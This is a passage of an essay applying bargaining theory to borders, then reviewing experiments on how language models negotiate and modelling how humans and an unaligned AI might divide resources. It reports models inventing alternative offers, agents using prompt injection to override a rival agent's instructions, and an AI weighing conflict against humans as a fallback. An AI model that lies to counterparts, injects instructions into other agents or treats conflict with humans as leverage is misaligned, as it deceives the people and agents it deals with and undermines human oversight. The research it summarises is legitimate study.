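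A signed paper could therefore serve the herders as well as a stream would, even if no court enforced it. The account is less helpful about outsiders, because a landless herder who didn't sign loses nothing if the agreement collapses.

In *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988), the anthropologist James Acheson describes how lobster fishers divided their waters by custom. A state licence gave its holder a legal right to fish in waters that the fishers of each harbour treated as their own. Someone who set traps in another harbour's waters might first find a knot tied around his buoy as a warning. If he stayed, somebody might cut his traps loose. Cutting traps is illegal, so those who did it kept quiet. The owner could retaliate, and conflicts sometimes spread, but most fishers stayed within the customary lines most of the time.

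Expectation alone holds the borders in Myerson's game, but the fishers also enforced theirs privately, and a newcomer needed the acceptance of a harbour's fishers to work there in peace. Having a few traps cut costs an intruder little compared with the value of a territory, so the threat would hardly keep people out if every boat from the next harbour came at once. It can work because most of those fishers already expect to stay away. Most also have their own waters to return to, and could lose traps there in retaliation.

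Near the shore, fishers could name the cove or rock where one harbour's waters ended. Farther out, where the sea has fewer marks, harbours often fished the same water. This fits the idea that landmarks make borders sharper, but distance might explain it too. The economist Kenneth Boulding argued that strength declines with distance from home, and *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* (Adamson and Kimbrough, 2018) extends his idea to predict how far territories reach and where people fight over them. A harbour may share its outer waters simply because they are too far away to be worth defending. But if harbours divided the water sharply at a prominent shoal far offshore, distance alone could not explain the pattern.

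Some fishing communities draw lots for the best sites instead of setting permanent borders. *Community-Level Natural Resource Management Institutions* (Kaivanto, 2018) explains these lotteries as a correlated equilibrium, in which everyone sees the result of the draw and each person does best to follow it if the others do. The draw works like the coin toss between Myerson's claimants, and it increases the expected value of the fishery because fewer boats compete for the same site. Repeated draws also avoid creating desperados, as long as everyone who fishes can take part. A fisher with a poor site this season may draw a good one next season, and he would risk that chance by forcing his way into a better one now.

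## What happens to a border when strength shifts

The herders settled on the stream after field 57 when each had an even chance of winning a fight. Suppose the western herder has bred a pack of guard dogs and would now win 60 percent of the time. A fight is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 fields to him, less than the 57 he already has. His neighbour has 43 fields and would expect only 30 from a fight. Neither would gain by starting a fight, so the border can stay where it is even though their relative strength has changed.

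If the western herder's chance of winning is *p* percent, he expects *p* − 10 fields from a fight and his neighbour expects 90 − *p*. The western herder prefers his 57 fields to a fight as long as *p* is below 67, and the eastern herder prefers his 43 as long as *p* is above 47. The border therefore survives while *p* is between 47 and 67. At 70 percent, both herders accept only borders that give the western herder between 60 and 80 fields, which rules out the old border at 57.

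Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, published in 1995, gives the general rule. Suppose the first of two states would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂, measured as shares of what they are disputing. Both then prefer any division between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂ to a war. It follows that an existing division *x* survives as long as *p* lies between

*x* − *c*₂ and *x* + *c*₁.

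The width of this band is the sum of what the two herders would lose in a fight. If each stood to lose 25 instead of 10, the stream would remain the border between 32 and 82 percent, and if each stood to lose only 2, between 55 and 59 percent. An old border can outlast the balance of strength that produced it because a herder who moved it by force would lose more in the fight than the extra land is worth.

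Each herder's own losses determine when he will challenge the border. If the dogs also cut the western herder's losses from 10 to 3, he would prefer a fight once his chance of winning passed 60 percent. A border that favours one herder survives a smaller gain in strength by the other. If the odds start even and each herder would lose 10 in a fight, the border at the stream survives a gain of up to 17 percentage points by the western herder, but only 3 by his neighbour. A border after field 50 would survive a gain of up to 10 by either herder.

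Under Nash's rule, the line would move with every change in strength, to field 60 at 60 percent and field 66 at 66 percent. If the herders treat the stream as settled, the line stays at 57 until the western herder would rather fight than accept it, and then moves several fields at once. State borders often stay in place for decades while the neighbours' armies and economies grow at different rates, which looks more like the second pattern. But the effort of renegotiating a treaty would by itself discourage small adjustments.

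Once the line has to move, the herders need a new stopping place, such as a second stream after field 66, which both would accept at 70 percent.

### When only one side knows

A hidden change in strength can leave no line that both herders would accept. Suppose the western herder knows that the dogs have raised his chance of winning to 75 percent, while his neighbour still thinks it is 50. The western herder will accept nothing less than 65 fields, and his neighbour will give him no more than 60. If both knew the true odds, they could agree on any line that gives the western herder between 65 and 85 fields.

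The western herder can say he has grown stronger, but he would have the same reason to say so if it were false. Fearon illustrates the problem with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it announced this, and Japan could not explain its plans without making them less likely to work. Fearon adds that a rising state may even seek a fight to show it is stronger than others realise.

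### Why the weaker side may fight first

Two herders may be unable to keep the peace even if they agree about the odds of winning a fight, now and in the future. The commitment problem is that a party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to today's terms. If the eastern herder expects his neighbour to use new strength to demand more land, he may prefer to fight while the odds are still even.

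A fight now is worth 40 to the eastern herder. The value of waiting depends on how much his neighbour will demand later. In Fearon's model, the rising side takes as much as the other side will concede rather than fight. But if both herders treat the stream as the settled border, the western herder will not reopen the question until he would rather fight than keep that border. The table shows the eastern herder's share in each case, if his neighbour's chance of winning a fight is about to rise. The last column assumes that when the western herder reopens the question, he takes only what a fight would bring him.

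| Western herder's chance after the rise | He takes all he can | The stream holds for as long as he prefers it to a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 43 |
| 65% | 25 | 43 |
| 70% | 20 | 40 |
| 80% | 10 | 30 |

If the eastern herder expects his neighbour to take all he can, he should fight early even if the neighbour's chance of winning will rise only to 55 percent. If he expects the neighbour to stop at the stream, he should fight early only if that chance will rise above 70 percent. A recognised stopping place can therefore ease the commitment problem by limiting what a declining party has to fear from a stronger neighbour.

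Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the parties save by not fighting. The herders save 20 between them, so if the western herder's chance of winning rises by more than 20 percentage points at once, even the least he would later accept leaves his neighbour worse off than a fight today. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. A rise of 30 points over ten years need not cause a war, because it is only 3 points a year.

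The western herder could try to compensate his neighbour in advance. Suppose the two care about the next ten years, and his chance of winning a fight will rise to 80 percent after the first. He can offer his neighbour all 100 fields for that first year, which is worth 10, a tenth of the strip's ten-year value. A fight over the remaining nine years would then be worth 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62 to him, so he would leave his neighbour at most 28. That gives the neighbour at most 38 in total, less than the expected 40 from fighting now. If the western herder's chance were to rise only to 75 percent, the same offer would bring the total to 42.5 and could keep the peace.

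In this account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects an invasion. Fearon points out that this side also has a commitment problem. If the eastern herder could commit to fighting over any later demand, his neighbour would gain nothing by making one after growing stronger, and the eastern herder would have no reason to fight early.

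The rising side can also give away some of its strength. The western herder might offer his neighbour half of every litter of puppies, which would keep the odds closer to even. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" this way. When one European power gained territory, others expected gains of their own, which reduced their reasons to attack it. This works only when the source of strength is something one party can hand over or limit.

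The outbreak of the First World War shows how hard it is to judge this problem's importance. German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to stay out of the Balkans once Russia was stronger. But German leaders also seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made Germany more willing to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

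### What narrows the band

A border can fail without any lasting change in strength if attacking first brings an advantage. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead victim can't retaliate for a broken promise.

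Suppose attacking first adds 5 percentage points to a herder's chance of winning. Two equally strong herders would each expect 45 fields from a surprise attack, and the eastern herder has only 43 with the border at the stream, so he attacks. The stream now lasts as the border only if the western herder's chance of winning an ordinary fight is between 52 and 62 percent. If surprise added more than 10 points, no line would be safe from attack, although both herders would still prefer many lines to a fight. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a herder who keeps talking gives his neighbour the chance to attack first.

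Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out peace by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in that advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the advantage more often makes other problems worse by leaving fewer lines that both sides can trust.

Guarding a border also narrows the band, so a line can become less stable as the two sides prepare to defend it. If each herder spends the equivalent of 3 fields on guarding the stream, and a fight would end the need for it, the stream survives as the border only between 50 and 64 percent. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

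Powell also considers a state whose leaders have their own reasons to fight. Suppose two brothers run the western farm. Whoever is in charge takes 80 percent of its income, and the other gets the rest. The brother in charge has an even chance of keeping his position in peacetime, but a victory would raise it to 90 percent. Peace at the stream is worth 28.5 to him on average, which is half of 57. If a fight would ruin a fifth of the strip, it is worth

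½ × 80 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 29.6.

The brother in charge prefers to fight, although the farm's expected total is 40 with a fight and 57 without one. A promise from his brother to share the income differently after taking over could prevent the fight, but he has no reason to believe it.

### Land that makes its owner stronger

Land can make a herder stronger by feeding animals or giving a view over the neighbour's fields. Each concession then changes the odds for the next round of bargaining. Suppose the herders are equally strong with the border after field 57, and each further field the western herder gains adds one percentage point to his chance of winning a fight. The eastern herder would rather give up 3 fields than fight, since he would still have 40. But once he has given them up, he expects only 37 from a fight, so he would rather give up 3 more. Each concession moves the border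 east, and with it the range of borders that both herders would accept rather than fight.

According to Powell, Fearon (1996) shows in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* that the two sides never fight if strength changes smoothly with land. In each round, the expanding state demands just enough to leave the other indifferent between yielding and fighting. This result is surprising because one might expect the state losing land to foresee its losses and fight at the start.

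For the herders, suppose one year counts for a tenth of the future. If the eastern herder yields *y* fields, he has 43 − *y* this year, and from next year his position is worth what he would then expect from a fight, 40 − *y*. Yielding is therefore worth

0.1 × (43 − *y*) + 0.9 × (40 − *y*) = 40.3 − *y*.

When *y* is 0.3, this equals the 40 he expects from a fight today. The border moves east by almost a third of a field each year, and his reason to resist never gets stronger.

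This peace counts against the conjecture, because the border never settles. Much of the result depends on the assumption that only one side can make demands. The model has a single equilibrium, so the eastern herder can't gain from a reputation for holding firm at a stream.

Fearon found that war becomes possible where a small piece of land causes a jump in strength. Suppose a ridge runs along field 58, and holding it would raise the western herder's chance of winning a war from 50 to 80 percent. He would then accept no fewer than 70 fields, which would leave the eastern herder at most 30. The eastern herder does better to fight now for an expected 40, even though the western herder has asked for only one field.

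In Fearon's model, even a small jump in one side's chance of winning can cause a war between patient states. Powell shows that this depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss, which is trivial compared with an endless future. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the value, only a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) is sure to cause fighting. If war destroys a fifth of the value, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points, and few rivers or hills would provide that much. Fighting also requires that the parties cannot divide the land finely enough to smooth out the jump.

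Finland faced such a choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. Stalin seems to have thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant partly because they had seen what he had just done in the Baltic states and didn't trust him to stop at the islands. In the war that followed, Finland kept its independence but lost much more land than the Soviet Union had first asked for.

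An army may stop at a river or ridge only for the military advantage, so these features raise the same difficulty as the hedges between animal territories. Lines with no military value, such as the boundary between two provinces on a plain, are a better test of whether prominence alone is enough to stop an army.

### Old provincial lines as new borders

Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, collected data on the new international borders that arose in the twentieth century through secession, partition and the use of force. They argue that states rarely invent a new line and instead choose earlier administrative frontiers. In their account, such a frontier solves a bargaining problem when states draw the border and a coordination problem afterwards. They found that states did not draw borders mainly to separate nationalities or to aid defence. Borders along old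 administrative lines later had fewer territorial disputes, and the disputes that did arise were much less likely to become military confrontations.

In *The temporal dynamics of new international borders*, Carter and Goemans (2014) followed new borders over time and found that those on old administrative lines became stable much faster. One would expect this if people on both sides already know the line and expect each other to respect it. Some of the difference could come from sorting, though. If neighbours quickly overturn the lines that suit them worst, the remaining lines will look more stable even if nobody's expectations have changed.

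Old lines might also last for reasons unrelated to prominence, and several explanations can fit the same border. The border between the Czech Republic and Slovakia follows the internal boundary of the former federation, which was once the frontier of the Kingdom of Hungary, and much of it runs through hills. It has survived without serious trouble since the two states separated peacefully in 1993. People may have respected it because they all knew it, because it already separated the territories of two working governments, or because few people live in the hills.

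Terrain is the easiest of these explanations to test. Carter and Goemans's finding about how states choose borders counts against the idea that states mostly wanted defensible ground. Terrain could still be part of why the borders last, because the officials who drew the old provinces often followed rivers and hills. Comparing administrative lines on flat land with new lines on equally flat land would be a stronger test.

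The administrative explanation is harder to exclude. Courts, tax records, roads and police forces stop at a provincial boundary, so moving it is expensive. That expense could keep a border in place even if neither side thought about what the other expected. Carter and Goemans's comparison favours old administrative lines over other lines, but the administrative explanation and the prominence explanation both predict that result.

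Equal strength is a less convincing rival explanation for many of these borders, because a province that leaves a large state is usually much weaker than that state. After 1991, Estonia at first asked Russia to restore the border in a 1920 treaty, while Russia kept to the line the Soviet government had drawn in the 1940s, which has remained the working border. The two states were never close to equal, so equality can't explain why the line has lasted. But two historical lines were available, and Russia, the stronger side, got the one it wanted.

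Choosing an old line may be a sign of good relations. Two governments that want to part quietly can easily accept a provincial boundary, while a conqueror may ignore it and leave a resentful neighbour. The border along the old line would be more peaceful even if following that line had no effect. A fairer comparison would include only borders of the same origin, such as those from secessions that followed an old line and those from secessions that did not.

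The political scientists Paul Huth, Sarah Croco and Benjamin Appel argue that international law can provide a focal point when one state clearly has the better legal claim to disputed land, because the settlement is then obvious to both sides. This could help a weaker state whose claim has no support from terrain. But the effect of law is hard to separate from that of history, since legal claims often rest on old borders. A state with a good legal case may also settle peacefully because it expects to win in court.

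### Old borders as grounds for new claims

A familiar border can also cause trouble when it lies in the wrong place. Suppose an old wall still marks the border the herders' grandfathers had after field 43. If the western herder's chance of winning falls to 45 percent, the range runs from 35 to 55, and the current border at 57 is no longer safe. The eastern herder could demand any line in that range, but if he demands the land up to the old wall, his neighbour can see where the demand ends. His neighbour may believe he will stop there, because he can say he is only taking back what his family lost.

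Carter and Scott Abramson study this effect in Europe in *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*. They compare areas by how much their borders varied in the past and find that claims emerged sooner where historical precedents were dense. The result held when they excluded the borders of states that survived after 1815. This is useful evidence against the administrative explanation, because many of the states left in the sample no longer had officials to maintain a boundary. However, local boundaries may have outlasted those states in some places.

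They also tested whether areas with many old borders simply attract more military conflict, which would itself produce more claims. A statistical analysis of the steps between cause and effect did not support this explanation. Terrain could also explain the result if the same valuable valleys drew repeated border changes in the past and new claims later. Because the study measures where states make claims, it supports the idea that old lines stand out but gives no reason to think that history makes borders safer overall.

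Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 shows both effects. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the boundaries between its republics became international borders, and Russia recognised Ukraine's border, which included Crimea. But Crimea had belonged to the Russian republic until 1954, and Russian leaders later used that earlier boundary to justify taking it. The 1991 border followed an administrative line, but it still failed when the Ukrainian government was in crisis and Russia could act with few immediate consequences.

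Changes in strength may help explain when states use such precedents. Abramson and Carter, in *Systemic Instability and the Emergence of Border Disputes*, found that states made most European territorial claims when the region's great powers were in crisis, as in 1848 and 1870. A power in crisis is less likely to defend someone else's border, so a claimant can expect to lose less by challenging it. On its own, this pattern would prove little if crises covered most years. But it fits the arithmetic of the strip, where an old grievance can be harmless for decades and become dangerous when the odds or the costs change.

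*The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims* (2017) discusses research finding that states have made fewer territorial claims in recent decades. One possible reason is a growing international norm against taking land by force. Such a norm would protect new lines as well as old provincial ones, so it can't by itself explain why Carter and Goemans found a difference between them. But many colonies became independent within their colonial boundaries after 1945, as opposition to conquest was growing. Comparing old lines from that period with other lines from earlier in the century would therefore mistake some of the norm's effect for an effect of prominence.

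## How language models bargain with people and with each other

Old provincial lines can work as borders because people on both sides already know them and expect each other to stop there. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned about such lines only from text, and it bargains according to written instructions called a prompt. The conjecture requires bargainers to respond when fallbacks change and to recognise the same prominent points as each other. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on whether language models do both.

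### A house for $225,000

In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), Shah, Agarwal and colleagues had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000, the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, and each knew only its own limit. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. In an earlier experiment with the same limits, people typically settled at $230,000, the middle of the range. The median price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Some of the models revealed their lowest price early when they played the seller, although they had been told not to.

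The researchers then changed each side's leverage. For example, a strong seller had several interested buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak one wanted to sell quickly in a recession. The table shows the median price, in thousands of dollars, when the models also had a description of the house and of recent sales nearby.

| | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
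| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Leverage had no effect on two of the models, and o4-mini agreed on a much higher price when the seller was weak than when the seller was strong. Only GPT-4.1-mini's prices moved in the expected direction, and only when the buyer's position changed. Without the description of the house, GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 every time.

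This is weaker evidence about fallbacks than it looks, because the prompts changed each side's circumstances but not the price limits. Even the strong seller's prompt gave $225,000 as the minimum. A model that took its limits from these numbers would have found the same range in every scenario, and Nash's rule would have given $230,000 each time. The prompts did change how urgently each side needed a deal, and in bargaining theory a more patient party does better, so the prices should still have moved somewhat. The buyer prompts printed in the paper also gave a target price of $225,000, the same as the seller's minimum, so a buyer that opened at that price and stayed there may only have been following its instructions.

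### GPT-5 against business students

*PieArena* reports much better bargaining by a language model. Zhu and colleagues had business students at an American university sell a property to GPT-5, a larger and newer model. In the 68 negotiations they analysed, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the total gain over the two fallbacks and the students took 39.7 percent. On the herders' strip, where a deal saves 20 fields, a western herder who took the same share as GPT-5 would move the line from field 50 to field 52.

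In a second exercise, students and GPT-5 negotiated job terms, and both could gain by trading one term for another. The students, who had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, took 53.8 percent of the gain, which was not significantly more than GPT-5's share.

The two experiments could disagree because of differences in the models, scaffolds or measures. A scaffold is software that guides a model through extra steps, and the one in *PieArena* made the model track what the other side seemed to want and plan each round. The scaffold can't explain GPT-5's success against the students in the property negotiation, because even without it GPT-5 got significantly more than they did. It did help weaker models. When GPT-4.1 played both sides of a job negotiation, it achieved 81 percent of the largest possible joint gain without the scaffold and 90 percent with it, compared with 87 percent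 for pairs of students.

The choice of model explains part of the difference. Shah and colleagues concluded that better models did not negotiate better, but all four models they tested were small. In that job negotiation, GPT-5 without a scaffold achieved 96 percent, significantly more than the students, and GPT-4.1 achieved significantly less than them. But newer models are not always better. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models in the test, achieved only 80 percent.

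The difference in what the two studies measured explains at least as much. Shah and colleagues tested whether the price changed with leverage, while Zhu and colleagues measured who got more. A buyer that always opens at the seller's minimum and hardly moves would fail Shah's test but might do very well on Zhu's measure. GPT-5's 60 percent therefore doesn't show that the model responds to fallbacks as the theory predicts.

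*PieArena* shows that most of the models it tested treat a fallback as a limit. Nearly all their deals were at least as good for them as walking away, and the lowest rate was 95 percent, for ERNIE-4.5. The models were stricter than Hoffman and Spitzer's subjects, many of whom gave up large fallbacks to split the money equally. But Zhu and colleagues narrowed 326 models to 13, partly through their walk-away test, so we can infer little from these figures about the excluded models.

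Neither experiment repeats Anbarci and Feltovich's test of how much people respond to a change in their fallbacks. A researcher could easily run the same test on models by raising one side's fallback in steps, changing nothing else in the prompt, and measuring how far the agreed price moves.

In these negotiations each side's fallback was private, so a negotiator could also lie about it. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for people. In *PieArena*, a version of the same model lied in 6 percent of cases when there were several terms to settle and in 47 percent when there was only a price. The herders know what a fight would bring each of them, but two parties who lack that knowledge and expect each other to lie can't use fallbacks to work out where a boundary could go.

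### The same total by different routes

Models and people may bargain very differently even when they do equally well. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three players traded coloured chips. Each player started with 10 chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value for each other colour, between 10 cents and $1 a chip. Players who valued a colour differently could both gain by trading it for green chips. Anyone could refuse a trade and keep the chips they had, so their fallbacks were fully secure, as Critch would want.

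In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible gain and groups of language models as much as 62 percent. People proposed trades that looked fair, but the others often refused them. GPT-4o proposed cautious trades that left a lot for the other side, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them. A program that estimated from past refusals what the chips were worth to the others did best, with up to 80 percent, even though it made selfish offers that often failed.

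The researchers never mixed the groups, so these totals don't show what would happen if GPT-4o traded with people. GPT-4o lost little by being generous because it was trading with copies that were equally generous. In a mixed group, people might accept its offers and keep asking for more, as Schelling's argument about retreat suggests.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run from MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each played every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations over matters such as a lease, a job and the price of a chair.

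Agents whose prompts emphasised warmth reached deals more often but got less from them. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made. Suppose a warm agent makes a deal 95 percent of the time and gains 9 fields from it, while a cold one makes a deal 75 percent of the time and gains 11. The warm agent averages 8.55 fields and the cold one 8.25, although the cold one would look better if only finished deals were counted.

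A party that knows only which model it faces therefore can't tell how firmly that model will bargain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which tests nine models on supply contracts, similarly warns that the shares the models obtained reflect its role-specific prompts and should not be read as the models' natural tendencies.

People may also struggle to negotiate several terms at once. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, had 32 people negotiate a rental with an AI landlord over one, three, five or seven terms. The participants' results held steady up to three terms and then fell sharply, unless a display showed them where agreement was likely. This may be a reason to prefer a simple line, because a herder can judge a border at the stream much more easily than a package of grazing dates, water rights and payments.

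### Finding the same answer

Models are very good at giving the same answer as their own copies. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match a partner of their own kind, and some had to avoid matching. The table shows how often two answers matched.

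| | No reason to match | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Much of the models' success at matching comes from being alike, since copies of the same model agreed 58 percent of the time without trying. But they also changed their answers to match a partner's. The number 1 made up about 6 percent of their answers when they had no reason to match and 79 percent when they did.

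These rates don't measure how often a person and a model would match. Suppose people stop at the herders' stream 60 percent of the time and in the middle 40 percent, while models stop at the stream 10 percent of the time and in the middle 90 percent. Two people would then match 52 percent of the time, two models 82 percent, and a person and a model 42 percent. The result is much better if the person and the model have the same favourite. Two fifths of Schelling's respondents also chose the number 1. If one of them had played one of these models, both would have written 1 about 32 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for two of his respondents.

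The last column of the table matters for ownership because in Myerson's game of rival claimants, one player must claim and the other defer. Copies of one model would be prone to both claim or both defer. A convention such as "the owner keeps it" could solve this by giving them different roles, but the experiment didn't assign different roles.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) also found that models coordinate about equally well. Across 25 models and 38 games, coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. In games like Schelling's puzzle about dividing $100, Anthropic's models claimed between 32 and 41 percent. Two such players would rarely clash, but they would leave between $18 and $36 unclaimed. On the strip, they would leave a wide band of unused fields between them instead of a border.

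### Where people and models look

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, come closer to comparing what people and models find prominent. They gave models the questions from two older experiments, in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which people tried to choose the same item from a list as each other. The models matched each other about as well as people did on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly less well on the Nottingham ones.

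On the Nottingham questions, people used several kinds of cue, while the model that the researchers examined most closely tended to pick whatever was central. More reasoning didn't help, and sometimes led a model to choose the first item in a shuffled list. Asking the models to choose what was most salient to humans also had little effect. But when the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched each other at least as often as people did.

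A preference for the middle would do no harm on the plain strip, where the middle is also the equal split. It could cause trouble if a stream runs after field 57 and the person on the other side has always thought of the stream as the border. A model could presumably learn the local custom if someone told it, but then the parties would no longer be relying on what each finds obvious.

The same researchers also used a game much like the one with discs on a grid. Two players each assign every disc to themselves or the other player. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The researchers paired a model's choices with those students had made in an earlier experiment. With plain instructions, the larger of two versions of an OpenAI model averaged 28.5 points and the students 32.0, and the model behaved much like a player who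 gives each disc to whoever is nearer. Telling it to be greedy hardly changed either average. The nearness rule that people follow with each other therefore also seems to work between people and this model.

With the smaller version, the model still averaged 28.5 points, but the human average fell to 18.8. A bargainer can therefore score well while coordinating badly with its partner.

The students had made their choices years before and were not responding to a language model. Live experiments in which people and language models try to find the same focal point without talking seem to be rare. Each side has to expect the other to choose the focal point, so it matters whether each adjusts to the other. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that their partner was "another person", the models wrote about this in their reasoning, but on average their answers barely changed.

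### What happens in the last round

A stopping place also depends on what each side expects the other to do later. Affonso tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round of this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

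The models differed most in the tenth and last round, when no one could punish a betrayal later. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro never did, although it had cooperated more than half the time until then, so a neighbour who saw only the first nine rounds could easily trust both models.

The models' behaviour also changed between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A herder learns over many years how his neighbour behaves at the border. If a model negotiates for the neighbour, an update could make that knowledge useless at once, even though the fields, the odds and the stream have not changed.

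### A partner labelled AI

People may also treat an AI partner differently regardless of how it behaves. To separate the effect of the label from that of behaviour, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, 2026) used only human players and presented some of them to the others as AI. More than 2,200 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points, for ten rounds with the same partners. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing.

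In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18 percent less per round than players labelled human. They were included in the final deal in 83.5 percent of rounds, compared with 88.2 percent for players labelled human. When a player labelled human faced one opponent of each kind and made a deal with only one of them, that partner was the other player labelled human 63 percent of the time. Players labelled AI split their two-person deals almost evenly between the two kinds of opponent.

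Exclusion explained less than a third of the earnings gap, and the rest came from worse terms. In their opening offers, players labelled human kept an average of 6.3 points for themselves and gave 3.3 to a "human" opponent and 2.4 to an "AI", while an equal split would give everyone 4. The gap appeared even in deals that all three players accepted. In two-person deals, players kept 5.4 points with an "AI" partner and 5.3 with a "human" one, which is not a clear difference.

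Bargaining theory suggests one reason for the lower offers. In a group of three, a player who refuses one partner has to make a deal with the other, so a player whom others tend to avoid has a worse fallback. People might also think that an AI has a weaker claim to an equal share, which would make the equal split a less reliable focal point between a person and an AI than between two people. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

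The gap was similar whether the instructions described the AI as independent (16.0p a round) or as acting for a person (14.8p), though the data can't rule out a modest effect. Someone who sends an AI to bargain for them may therefore get worse terms even if it bargains exactly as they would.

### Bargaining with nothing to lose

In the experiments with real models, none had a fallback of its own at stake. Qian and colleagues paid people in dollars for what they gained from trading chips, but only told GPT-4o to gain as much as it could. A model that sells a house too cheaply has failed to follow an instruction but, unlike a person, has not lost any money of its own. Its respect for a fallback therefore shows how well it carries out a task for somebody else, and is little evidence of how it would bargain over something it needed itself.

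The rules of the house sale and the chip game also kept each party from breaking into the other's house or taking its chips during the talks, so these experiments can't show whether a boundary is what keeps a fallback safe. The closest any agent came to attacking the other's fallback was through prompt injection, a tactic in the MIT competition in which one agent slips text into the conversation to override the other's instructions. If this works, the targeted agent may stop following its instruction to walk away at a certain price. Vaccaro and colleagues list prompt injection among the tactics that existing negotiation theory doesn't fully explain.

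Researchers could test the effect of protection directly by having two models bargain over the herders' partly fenced strip and letting one of them threaten a raid. If the models respond to threats as Nash's theory predicts, the line should move in the raider's favour when a raid is possible and return to the middle when a fence prevents it.

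## Whether a stable line could hold between humans and AI systems

An AI system that pursued its own goals could lose the labour, chips and electricity it runs on if bargaining with humans broke down, whereas a language model selling a house on someone's behalf loses nothing of its own if the sale falls through. Humans would have something to lose too, and how much each side stood to lose would depend on how well it could manage without the other.

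The shopkeeper and the racketeer illustrated Mohseni's formula for the human fallback. Mohseni has built a full model of the relationship between two parties, the human population and all the AI systems in use. He infers both parties' preferences from what they reliably do, so the model doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings. The model has four main parts.

- Each side has a no-interaction baseline. For humans, it is life before AI. For the AI, it is what it could now produce with all the resources and no human help, even though humans built it.
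- The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. An AI with θ = 0 produces nothing without humans, and an AI with θ = 1 does not need them.
- Conflict has a cost for each side. If bargaining fails, humans lose a fraction δ of what they had before AI. The AI loses γ, measured as a fraction of its full output. These losses can push the disagreement point below the baselines.
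- Alignment, α, is the weight that the human payoff has in the AI's own payoff. If α is 0, the AI leaves humans resources only when doing so serves its other goals.

### A quarter of the resources

The two sides divide one stock of resources. If humans get a share *x*, their payoff is

*u* = 1 − e⁻ˢˣ,

where *s* is the productivity of the resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, which gave them a payoff of about 0.63. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive. Humans then reach 0.63 with a quarter of the resources, because 4 × ¼ is 1 again.

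Now suppose the AI does not care about humans at all. As long as humans keep enough to go on working, leaving them a share *x* gives the AI a fraction 1 − *x* of its full output. If bargaining fails, it gets θ − γ. It therefore accepts a human share only if

*x* < (1 − θ) + γ.

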